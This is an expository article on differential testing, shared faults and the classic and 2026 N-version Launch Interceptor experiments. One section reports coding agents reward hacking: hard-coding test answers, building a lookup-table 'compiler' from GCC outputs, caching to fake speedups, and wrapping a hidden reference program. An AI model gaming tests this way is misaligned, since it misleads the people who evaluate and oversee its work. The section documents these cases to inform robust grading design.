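# Differential testing against reference implementations and the errors it misses

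## How differential testing works and what agreement shows

Differential testing finds mistakes in software by running two or more programs that should do the same job on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. A difference suggests that at least one of the programs is wrong. If the outputs match, the tester moves on to the next input. Compiler developers, database teams and organisers of programming contests all use this method, and people who grade code written by AI increasingly use it too.

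The program under test is the *candidate*. The second program is usually a *reference implementation*, or reference for short, which the tester has some reason to trust. It may be older than the candidate, simpler, or already in use. Nobody has to write down the right answers in advance, so the method scales to millions of tests. However, if both programs make the same mistake, they agree and the test doesn't reveal it.

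### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to judge the output, which testers call an *oracle*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Entering 1900 is easy, but judging the answer requires knowing that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, and that rule has to come from outside the function. A person can supply that rule, but to judge how a compiler handles 600 lines of random code, they would have to work through the program by hand.

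In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but finding the right output is too hard in practice. Many useful programs fit this definition, because people often write a program to find an answer they don't know. One remedy was a "pseudo-oracle", a second program written independently to the same specification. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a 2025 survey, applies the term to differential testing.

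The method got its present name and scale from McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), which describes several years of testing C compilers at the computer maker Digital. Because human judgement was more expensive than computer time, McKeeman let machines generate and run huge numbers of tests and had a person look only when results differed. He compared this to particle physics, where researchers search millions of dull events for a few interesting ones.

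Language models also get expected outputs wrong more often than inputs. In the preliminary study for *Nexus* (2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano wrote complete tests for seven sets of programming problems. In each set, the expected output was at fault in about 80% or more of the wrong tests, and the input in the rest. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) looked at inputs on which three accepted contest programs agreed, and found that the outputs two models proposed matched the programs' answer only 28% and 50% of the time. These are small models, and stronger ones should do better. Still, if a program can compute the answer, there is little reason to have a model guess it. The pipeline in *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) therefore has a model propose only the inputs, and gets the expected outputs by running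 reference implementations that have already passed some checks.

### The method on a small example

Suppose a programmer has written a fast sorting routine. It splits a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front elements. When the front elements are equal, the merge wrongly keeps one and discards the other, so given 7, 2, 9, 2 the routine returns 2, 7, 9.

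The reference is a sort that a beginner could write. It finds the smallest remaining element, moves it to the output, and repeats. It would be too slow for a list of a hundred million numbers, but it is fast enough for a list of ten and short enough to check by eye.

A *generator* produces the inputs, usually at random within the rules of the task. To test a sorting program, it can draw ten whole numbers. Richer inputs take far more work. McKeeman described seven levels of quality for test programs, from random characters to code that resembles what people write. Random characters rarely got past the part of a compiler that splits text into words. Comparisons first became interesting at the fourth level, where programs had correct grammar and types, because some of the tests only began to compile and run at that level.

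Both programs run on the same list, and a *comparator* checks whether their outputs count as the same. For plain numbers, it can check that the outputs are equal element by element. That rule is too strict for sorting people by surname, since two people named Smith may come out in either order. McKeeman had a similar problem with rounding, which made some numerical outputs differ in their last digits, so he had the test programs print only a few significant digits.

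Reducing a failing input makes the fault easier to find. Suppose the two sorts disagree on 41, 7, 88, 7, 15, 60, 3, 92, 28, 54. A small script deletes one element at a time, runs both programs again, and keeps the deletion if they still disagree. It ends with 7, 7, for which the candidate returns a single 7, which suggests that it drops duplicates. McKeeman's version tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines down to a few lines. It was not unusual for this to take 10,000 compilations.

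When the programs disagree, someone has to decide which one is wrong. In the sorting example, the definition of sorting settles it, because a sorted list must contain every element of the original. The decision is often harder, and *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, lists this difficulty among the main limits of pseudo-oracles. The comparison program is sometimes more likely to be wrong than the program under test. At Digital, most of the bugs found were in the comparison compilers.

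### What a match or a difference can mean

Take one input that has exactly one right output. There are five possible outcomes.

| Candidate's output | Reference's output | Comparison | Result if the tester trusts the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Match | Correct pass |
| Wrong | Right | Difference | Fault found |
| Right | Wrong | Difference | False rejection |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Difference | Correct rejection, with a wrong "expected" answer |
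| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Match | False pass |

When the outputs differ, a person can investigate whether the candidate or the reference is wrong. If both are wrong in different ways, the programmer may "repair" the candidate until it reproduces the reference's mistake. Automatic grading usually skips this investigation, so when the reference is wrong, a correct candidate loses marks and the fault in the reference remains.

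A match prompts no investigation, so an error that both programs make goes unnoticed. Suppose two programmers each write a sorting routine, and both read "sort the values" as "list the distinct values in order". Their routines would give the same wrong answer for every list with a repeated value, and testing ten million more lists would not reveal the error. Misreading the specification is only one cause of such a *shared fault*. Hoffman (1998) points out in *A Taxonomy for Test Oracles* that common hardware, compilers, operating systems and algorithms can all introduce the same error in both programs, so confidence in a match should grow as the two programs have less in common.

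But Hoffman also notes that an oracle that predicts everything a program does must be at least as complex as that program, and the more complete the oracle, the more likely a difference comes from a fault in it. The slow, simple sort is a decent compromise. It is easy to get right and has little in common with the candidate, though it can only check lists short enough for it to finish sorting.

Writing the two programs separately helps less than one might hope, since experiments have found *correlated failures*, meaning that such programs fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Differential testing misses more of a fault's failures when the fault has a higher *overlap ratio*, which is the share of its failures on which the other program gives the same wrong output.

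If a task has several valid outputs, the two programs can also both be right and produce different outputs. A comparator that requires equal outputs falsely rejects the tested program in this case too.

### How many inputs it takes

A candidate passes a whole run only if no input produces a difference. Apart from shared faults, the usual reason for a false pass is that no input ever triggered the mistake. The chance of this is easy to work out. If a random input triggers a fault with probability *p*, called its failure rate, then one input misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them triggers it is therefore

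1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The faulty sort fails whenever a list contains a repeated value. If the generator draws ten numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, they form 45 pairs, and each pair matches with probability one in a million, so the probability *p* that a list triggers the fault is about 0.000045. A thousand random lists then have a 4.4% chance of triggering it at least once, and a hundred thousand have a 98.9% chance. If the generator instead draws numbers between 1 and 20, *p* is about 0.93, so the first list will probably trigger the fault.

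The candidate and the reference are the same in both cases, but the failure rate depends on the generator as well as the fault. Passing a thousand random tests therefore means little until one knows how the tester drew the inputs. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the chance of detection, because an input that triggers the fault must still produce a difference, and it won't if the reference makes the same mistake.

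Real generators also vary in this respect. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compares several ways of choosing inputs on a pool of AI-written solutions to 41 recent contest problems, all of which had passed the public sample tests. Inputs designed by a coding agent caught 95.2% of the pool, while the strongest older method caught 80.9% at the same budget and so missed about four times as many. These percentages are relative to that pool, so they rank the generators but do not measure how many wrong programs would escape in general.

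### One trusted reference, or several programs nobody trusts

Much of differential testing in industry compares a program with an earlier version of itself. In 2019, Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams use the method. A typical test there runs a sample of real data, or generated data, through a "base" version and a changed "test" version, then compares the outputs. About 70% of the teams chose a base they already knew was good, such as the version in live use. One engineer wrote that the correct solution was "almost impossible to find", so no one could write ordinary expected values.

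The team treats the base version as correct and any difference as a fault in the new version unless someone can explain it. This works well for catching accidental changes, but it cannot catch an old fault that the new version has inherited, because both versions then give the same wrong output.

Without a trusted program, the tester can compare several untrusted ones with each other. A difference then shows only that at least one of them has a bug, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) notes about sets of programs that a language model has written for the same task. To judge any single program, the tester needs another rule, commonly a majority vote. McKeeman proposed running a million tests on competing compilers and counting how often each one disagreed with the majority. The losing developers could fix their bugs or "prove the majority wrong". The majority's answer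 is evidence of the right one, but it can be mistaken.

Testing against a trusted reference relies on that one program being correct, but people can at least examine it for errors. Taking a majority vote among several programs limits the harm from a single faulty one, but the vote fails when most of the programs share a mistake.

### Why people who grade AI-written code use fresh inputs

When developers score a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code by itself) on passing tests, they use the tests as a proxy for the working code they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that write the answers to particular tests directly into their code. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the intended work.

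*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which an agent was asked to build a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded that version because the table scored higher.

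Hidden tests caught the table, but they are finite, and most benchmarks use tests prepared in advance. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held back up to ten test cases per contest problem, and no hard-coded solution to a well-posed problem passed them. But in three cases, a program that was not a general solution passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the test inputs were badly distributed.

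Differential testing goes further by drawing new inputs at grading time and computing the expected answers with the reference. There are 10^60 possible ordered lists of ten whole numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, so a table of stored answers is useless against a fresh random sample. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, uses this method for tasks in which agents have to speed up existing libraries. Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own graders while building the benchmark. In one attack on a cryptography library, a cache that returned stored results for repeated inputs made a function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the benchmark's own solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

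Comparison with an outside program also helps catch honest mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found that agents tend to stop once their own tests pass, and those tests repeat any misreading of the specification in the code. In one task, two agents made the same unrequested library upgrade, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One agent never noticed the change and failed the task. The other compared its version with the original application, saw the difference and undid the upgrade.

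Even with fresh inputs, writing a correct program may not be the easiest way to score well, because a program only has to be right on the kind of input that the generator produces. Without memorising anything, the faulty sort would have about a 96% chance of passing a grader that drew a thousand lists from the wide range. A candidate can also get a perfect match by running the reference. One of the attacks that beat an early grader in *Multi-step SWE* was a small wrapper that unpacked a hidden copy of the official program and passed the work to it. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) ask agents to rebuild existing software from a working copy and its documentation, so every agent has the reference, and the graders have to rule out submissions that merely wrap it.

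The verdict, then, is only as reliable as the reference, the generator and the comparator. Some benchmarks ship with wrong references. A less obvious problem occurs when the generator produces inputs that the task does not allow. Most programs will return something for an illegal input, and the grader will use the reference's output as the right answer. In a study by Liang and colleagues, a method of mutating test inputs seemed to catch 11 to 13 percentage points more wrong submissions than the starting tests did when one accepted program was the reference. When the other accepted programs also had to give the same answer for each input, the gain shrank to about 2 points or vanished. Two reviewers examined 300 of the inputs on which the accepted programs had failed or given different answers, and the researchers estimated from their judgements that about 94% of such inputs broke the rules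 of the task.

An over-strict comparator can push agents towards hard-coding answers, which graders want to prevent. *EvilGenie* includes nine problems with defective tests, many of which accept just one of several valid outputs. An honest solution to such a problem may be unable to pass. The three commercial coding agents in the study hard-coded answers on two to four of those nine problems, compared with at most 2.1% of the 145 well-posed ones. Noise can also make identical programs appear to differ. One of the Google engineers reported running the same program as both base and test and still seeing a significant regression.

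## The Launch Interceptor experiment with students in 1986 and AI agents in 2026

To measure how often separately written versions of a program make the same mistake, researchers can run them all on the same inputs and compare each one with a trusted reference. Two teams have done this with the same small anti-missile program. Students wrote the versions for the 1986 study, and AI coding agents wrote those for the 2026 study. In both studies, the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain.

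### Several versions and a vote

Both experiments tested *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The system runs every version and uses the majority output, so it still produces the right output when only one version fails. Hardware engineers already did much the same with three copies of a component and a voter.

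Some engineers soon relied on two versions of a program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, which had two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings. The system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when they disagreed.

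How much safety multiple versions add depends on whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 in a trillion. A system that runs once a second would go wrong about once in ten thousand years. If the three versions always fail together, it would go wrong about every twelve days, as often as with a single version.

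Advocates of dual programming used the same assumption to argue for cheaper testing, proposing to run two versions on many inputs and accept the output whenever they agreed. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had worked this way and could therefore have missed faults the versions shared. They decided to test the assumption.

### Twenty-seven student programs and a "gold" reference

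The task came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes, and checks 15 "launch interceptor conditions". For example, one condition holds if at least one set of three consecutive points does not fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the conditions according to tables in the input and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It outputs 241 true-or-false values, made up of a 15-by-15 array, a list of 15 values and the launch decision.

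Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They could consult any book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because testing them all on the same set might have removed the same faults from each.

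Knight and Leveson used a 28th program, which they called the gold program, as the reference. Another group had written it in Fortran for an earlier experiment and run it on several million inputs. Knight and Leveson's team translated it into Pascal and reviewed it closely again. A student's program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's.

In that earlier experiment, programs that did the same calculation in a different order had appeared to fail because rounding made their results slightly different. The students therefore had to compare real numbers with a supplied function, REALCOMPARE, which compared only the first six significant digits.

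From May to September 1984, fifteen computers ran all the programs on one million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The programs averaged about 700 failures each.

But on each of 1,255 inputs, two or more of the 27 programs failed. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, exactly three failed on 343, and eight failed on two of them.

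Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 28 programs, including the gold one, might share a fault that their method could not detect. They thought this very unlikely, and more shared faults would only have strengthened their argument. But a tester comparing the students' programs with the gold one would miss such a fault in all 27. The data make it unlikely that the gold program shared a fault with only a few others. No input made more than eight programs differ from it, so if it was ever wrong, at least 19 students' programs gave exactly the same 241 values.

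### The test for independence

Programs that fail independently will still sometimes fail on the same input by accident. To see whether 1,255 was too many, Knight and Leveson worked out how many accidents to expect. Call the programs' failure rates *p*₁ to *p*₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails is

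*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)],

where each term replaces one program's chance of success with its chance of failure. That leaves

*P*ₘₒᵣₑ = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

as the probability that two or more fail together. Over *n* inputs, the expected number of joint failures is *n* × *P*ₘₒᵣₑ. If *K* is the number observed, then

*z* = (*K* − *nP*ₘₒᵣₑ) / √(*nP*ₘₒᵣₑ(1 − *P*ₘₒᵣₑ))

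gives the distance between the two in standard deviations.

Shape of Code's 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* puts the number of tests on which more than one student program should have failed, if failures were independent, at about 127. The observed number was about ten times that. Knight and Leveson calculated *z* = 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

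This doesn't mean the students copied. All the shared faults that the preliminary analysis found involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. Failures are correlated whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand, so the formula predicts that two given programs fail together on one in a million. They actually fail together on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one in ten thousand overall. Joint failures are therefore a hundred times as frequent as the formula predicts, even though the programmers never influenced each other.

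Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that some failures in the student programs were correlated even though the programmers had made apparently different logical errors in different parts of the solution. The failures were correlated because the same special cases had caused difficulty in each part.

### Comparing cosines instead of angles

Other joint failures occurred because students made the same mistake as each other. About half of the 45 faults in the 27 programs involved two or more programs. One concerned three points on a straight line. In another, four students independently made a mistake in comparing angles.

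One of the conditions holds if three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is part of the input. For the first case, the four students compared the cosine of the angle with the cosine of π − ε instead of comparing the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic because the cosine falls steadily as the angle grows from 0 to π. But near π the cosine hardly changes, and REALCOMPARE compares only six digits.

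If ε = 0.0005, the limit is 3.14109 radians. An angle of 3.14079 radians is smaller, so the condition holds, and six digits are enough to show this. The cosine of the limit is −0.99999988 and that of the angle is −0.99999968. Both round to −1.00000 at six digits, so a program that compares cosines at that precision treats the angles as equal and reports that the condition does not hold.

This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in a million inputs, depending on the program. It made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson blamed the fault on a lack of understanding of numerical analysis, not on the specification.

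### The dispute over the experiment

People developing N-version programming did not welcome the result, and much of the criticism came from Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them somewhat heatedly in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis wrote that the numbers measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were better than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. In one of Kelly's experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs. They also noted that the failures of one of their participants, who had more than ten years of professional experience, were correlated with those of a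 student who had none.

Joseph objected that an acceptance test of 200 inputs was far too small for software on which lives depend. A test that small could easily miss faults. One student had typed a wrong array index, so the program used one point's *y*-coordinate in place of another's. This fault caused 1,297 failures in the main run, and a program that fails that often has a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests. But the students had already tested their own programs, and Knight and Leveson deliberately kept the acceptance test short to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. They also cited an experiment with eight versions of another program, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. People may well overlook the same special cases in their tests as in their programs.

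Another of Joseph's objections matters more for differential testing. The experiment counted two programs as failing together if both were wrong on the same input, even if their outputs differed. Joseph argued that a voter will choose a wrong output only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system whose versions all disagree produces no result, which is also a failure. That is a fair answer for an aircraft, but not for a test, where two different wrong outputs reveal a fault. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where two students' programs would have agreed on a wrong answer. The overlap ratio measures such agreement directly.

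The critics also argued that the task was too small to allow real variety. Its specification ran to six pages, while a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, used 64 pages for a flight-control program. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because they had left out all advice on how to write the program. The longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the versions more alike. Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the Los Angeles group had tested for independence. That group had counted identical faults, but programs can also fail together because of different faults. A NASA-led team that included Kelly collected the data needed to test for independence on 20 programs and also rejected it.

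Hoover and McCullough, who were outside this quarrel, raised a more technical objection in *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), a report from the software verification company ORA. They argued that two correct programs can disagree when an input lies very close to a limit. Each condition is either true or false, so a tiny rounding error can change the answer, and a difference from the gold program then does not prove that a program is wrong. Comparing only six digits does not remove such borderline inputs, because there is still a point at which "equal" becomes "less than".

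They also found places where the specification was unstable. One condition uses the distance from a point to the line through two other points, or the distance to those points if they coincide. When the two points nearly coincide, the line through them can run in any direction, and a tiny change in the input can take the distance from zero to its maximum.

ORA studied programs by other students and did not count how many of the 1986 failures were of this kind, though some probably were. The cosine fault is more than a rounding problem, because the two angles in the example above differ by about 30 times the smallest difference that REALCOMPARE can detect, so the program that misses it is wrong. By itself, the fault also accounts for only eight joint failures.

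The structure of the task may also have increased the correlation. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) attributes this to *error masking*. Most conditions are true if at least one set of points qualifies, so a program that misjudges one set still gets the right answer when another set qualifies. Mistakes become visible only on inputs where no other set hides them, and these inputs are the same for every program. Bishop estimates that masking could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts, and suggests that this task may be close to a worst case. However, versions in NASA's experiment also failed together, although there was little masking.

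None of this supports the assumption of independence, but it does make the factor of ten a poor guide to other software. Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. Butler and Finelli add that, for very reliable programs, such experiments can disprove independence but cannot establish it. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a team would have to test for more than a thousand years to have a reasonable chance of seeing it.

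Comparing versions was still a useful way to find bugs. Bishop reports that testing Launch Interceptor programs against each other found 18 of 27 known faults, the same number that more laborious methods found. The testers in that study counted a fault as found only if the majority was right, so they did not count cases where two faulty programs outvoted a correct one.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

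In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave AI agents the specification from which 27 students had each written a program in 1986. They combined five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 language models, ranging from small ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each combination attempted one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents also received 15 worked examples and the code for REALCOMPARE, but no hints about algorithms.

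The acceptance test again consisted of 200 random inputs, and 48 programs passed it. In twelve of the other 21 cases, the agent had failed to produce the required file. Five programs crashed at once, and four gave a wrong output. The reference was a new Python program, which Ron and colleagues had checked with 82 tests of boundary cases.

On the million inputs of the main run, 27 of the 48 agent programs never failed, including all 11 admitted Codex programs. Of the 27 student programs, 6 never failed. The agent programs averaged 387.44 failures, about half the students' average, and one program's 10,469 failures made up more than half of the agents' total.

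The table compares the joint failures in the two studies.

| Programs | Number | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 27 | about 127 | 1,255 | 100.51 |
| Agents, all languages (2026) | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 29.20 |
| Agents, Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 80.69 |
| Agents, Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 186.93 |
| Agents, Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 253.30 |

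Joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number for the agents and ten times for the students, but the lower ratio does not mean the agents were more independent. The agents' worst program fails so often that it alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. *K* also counts each input once, whether two programs fail on it or eighteen.

The 419 failures seen in programs in all three languages appear to be on the same inputs. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The two programs were in different languages in 81 of the 121 pairs and came from different agent systems in 87. These counts fit one group of 16 programs, four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust, that all failed on the same 419 inputs. This group would account for 120 of the pairs, and two other programs would form the last one.

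Switching to another language or vendor was supposed to produce different mistakes. For this fault it made no difference.

### The wrong circle

The 419 failures came from two conditions about circles. The ninth condition holds if some three points, with given gaps between them in the list, do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. The fourteenth also requires that some three points with those gaps fit inside a circle of a second radius. To check either condition, a program must find the *minimum enclosing circle*, the smallest circle that contains the three points. Many agents instead computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points.

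If all the angles of the triangle are smaller than 90 degrees, the smallest circle that contains it is the circumcircle. If one angle is larger, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0). Their circumcircle has a radius of 13, because only a large circle curves gently enough to pass through three points that are nearly in line. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

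Ron and colleagues print an example that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Pascal. The code first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter, but it still computes the circumcircle afterwards.

This fault appears on only about one input in 2,400, even though flat triangles are common among random points. Error masking probably explains the low rate. When the input has many points, another three will often be too far apart to fit, so the condition really does hold and the wrong circle doesn't change the result.

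### If one of these programs were the reference

A fault that shows on 419 inputs per million is easy to miss. The chance that 200 random inputs all avoid it is

(1 − 0.000419)^200 ≈ 0.92,

so a program with this fault passes the acceptance test about 92% of the time. It would take about 7,100 random inputs to have a 95% chance of catching it, and that assumes a correct reference.

Suppose a tester had picked one of the 16 programs as the reference. This could easily happen, because the program comes from a capable model, passed its acceptance test and has reasonable-looking code. The other 15 programs with the same failures would match it on all one million inputs, while the 27 programs that never failed would each differ from it 419 times. A tester who trusted the reference would therefore reject every correct program and accept 15 faulty ones.

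A tester with all 48 programs would probably notice that something was wrong, because 27 of them would disagree with the reference on the same 419 inputs and all give the same answer. Someone grading a single program would not see that agreement.

Among the possible pairs of the 48 programs, there are 351 in which neither program failed and 121 in which both failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues did not report whether the wrong outputs in those 121 pairs were identical, but they probably were, because a condition can only be true or false, so two programs that get the same condition wrong give it the same value. If so, 472 pairs would agree on all one million inputs, and in about a quarter of those pairs both programs would be wrong on some inputs.

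That fraction may not hold for other tasks, because it comes from one specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and language. Repeating the experiment would produce different counts. The models also learned from much of the same text, just as students on one course learn from the same textbook. Later research on many contest problems gives a broader picture of how often AI-written programs fail together.

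### What voting repaired and what it left

Ron and colleagues regard their results as good news for N-version programming, and they have some reason to. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times.

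The circle fault also caused that maximum. Voting removed almost every mistake that a program made alone, including nearly all those of the worst program, but it could not help when two of the three members failed on the same 419 inputs. The published figures are consistent with 18 programs failing on these inputs, the group of 16 and two others with additional faults. In that case, 5,406 of the groups of three have at least two such members, and if each of them fails 419 times, the average over all groups of three is 130.96. This one set of shared failures therefore accounts for nearly all the errors that remained after voting.

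Voting helped the students' programs more than the agents'. Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, about a 17-fold improvement, compared with 3-fold for the agents. The students made more mistakes, but their mistakes were more varied. In both cases the improvement was far smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. An average group of three students' programs would then have failed about once per million tests, but it failed about 40 times. For the agents, the expected number was about 0.3 and the actual number was 131.

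*Reasoning about the Reliability*, a paper on systems with two different channels, points out that the 1986 results show a considerable average benefit but don't help to assess any single system. Averages for the agents' programs have the same limitation. Most groups of three were perfect, and most of the others failed 419 times, but without a correct reference, no one could tell from a group's behaviour which kind it was.

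### Was the specification to blame?

The two studies differ on whether programmers made the same mistakes because they misunderstood an ambiguous sentence in the specification or despite understanding the task. Rewriting the sentence would fix the first problem, but a better specification wouldn't help much with the second.

In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, an inconsistency or an omission in the specification. They had rewritten it after an earlier group found ambiguities in it. Ron and colleagues used the same specification but conclude that most of the errors came from weaknesses in it.

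Their own analysis of the faults supports this only in part. The circle fault dominates the results, but the specification clearly requires the three points to fit "within or on a circle" of a given radius, so an agent that computes the circumcircle has made a mistake in geometry. Most of the rarer faults are also geometry mistakes, such as using a wrong formula for the radius, or measuring the distance to a line segment when the task requires the distance to an infinite line.

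Other experiments found more problems with specifications. Bishop describes a German project on reactor software in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Only 18 faults remained after acceptance testing, and 10 of those came from the specification. Misreadings are harder to find than ordinary coding errors, which tend to show up early.

The Launch Interceptor specification does have at least one real weakness, which again concerns angles. Two lines that meet at a point form an angle on either side, and the two angles add up to a full circle. The glossary of the 1986 document expressly permits programmers to use either one. In exact arithmetic, checking that the smaller angle is below π − ε gives the same answer as checking that the larger one is above π + ε. But the tolerance of REALCOMPARE is relative, so it allows a larger difference between large numbers than between small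 ones, and the two checks can give different answers on borderline inputs. The reference in the 2026 study used the smaller angle. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that used the larger one, and Ron and colleagues counted the resulting differences as failures, although the glossary allows either angle.

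## How a shared fault delays or prevents detection

The two Launch Interceptor experiments counted how often programs fail together. A tester also needs to know how many more tests it takes to find a shared fault and whether the fault can go undetected permanently. Susan Brilliant and John Knight modeled this mathematically in an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987).

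Engineers were already relying on such comparisons. The developers of the Airbus A310's slat and flap programs skipped the usual tests of separate modules because the two versions "each provide for the other the most stringent test environments". After the 1986 experiment, Brilliant and Knight at first thought this was a dangerous way to test critical software. They became less pessimistic when they examined the students' faults one by one. Very few pairs of faults behaved identically. Much more often, two faults gave the same wrong output on some inputs, but each also caused failures on inputs where the other did not.

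### Joint failures that match and joint failures that differ

Brilliant and Knight call the set of inputs on which a fault causes a failure the fault's *failure subspace*. If the candidate and the other program each contain a fault, both fail on inputs where the two subspaces overlap, but the tester notices only if their wrong outputs differ. For example, the faulty sort that drops duplicates turns 7, 2, 9, 2 into 2, 7, 9, so comparing it with a program that loses both 2s and returns 7, 9 would reveal the fault.

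The model therefore needs four probabilities for a random input.

| Which faults cause a failure | Probability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | *a* | Difference |
| Only B | *b* | Difference |
| Both, with different wrong outputs | *d* | Difference |
| Both, with the same wrong output | *s* | Match |

Fault A has a total failure rate of *p* = *a* + *d* + *s*. A perfect oracle would detect every failure, so it would find the fault after 1/*p* tests on average.

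### The expected number of tests

Brilliant and Knight assume that the tester investigates every difference and repairs each fault as soon as it shows, without introducing new ones. They also assume that no other fault in the candidate hides A. Testing then becomes a three-state Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state.

At the start, the tester knows of neither fault. With probability *a* + *d*, a test reveals A, and the process reaches its final state. With probability *b*, only B causes a failure, so the tester repairs B and the process moves to an intermediate state, in which A is still unknown but B can no longer hide it. Otherwise the outputs match and nothing changes.

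In the intermediate state, every failure of A produces a difference, so finding it takes another 1/*p* tests on average. Let *T* be the average number of tests from the start. The first test always counts as one. After it, the process is in the intermediate state with probability *b*, or still at the start with probability 1 − *a* − *b* − *d*. Therefore

*T* = 1 + *b*/*p* + (1 − *a* − *b* − *d*)*T*,

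which gives

*T* = (*p* + *b*) / (*p*(*a* + *b* + *d*)).

The overlap ratio of fault A is *r* = *s*/*p*, so *a* + *d* = (1 − *r*)*p*. Dividing *T* by the 1/*p* tests that a perfect oracle needs gives the delay factor

(*p* + *b*) / ((1 − *r*)*p* + *b*).

For a given *p* and *r*, the delay depends only on *b*, which measures how often the other program's fault shows up alone. Brilliant and Knight work out two cases. If the two faults are equally frequent and never give different wrong outputs on the same input, then *b* = (1 − *r*)*p* and the factor becomes

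(2 − *r*) / (2 − 2*r*).

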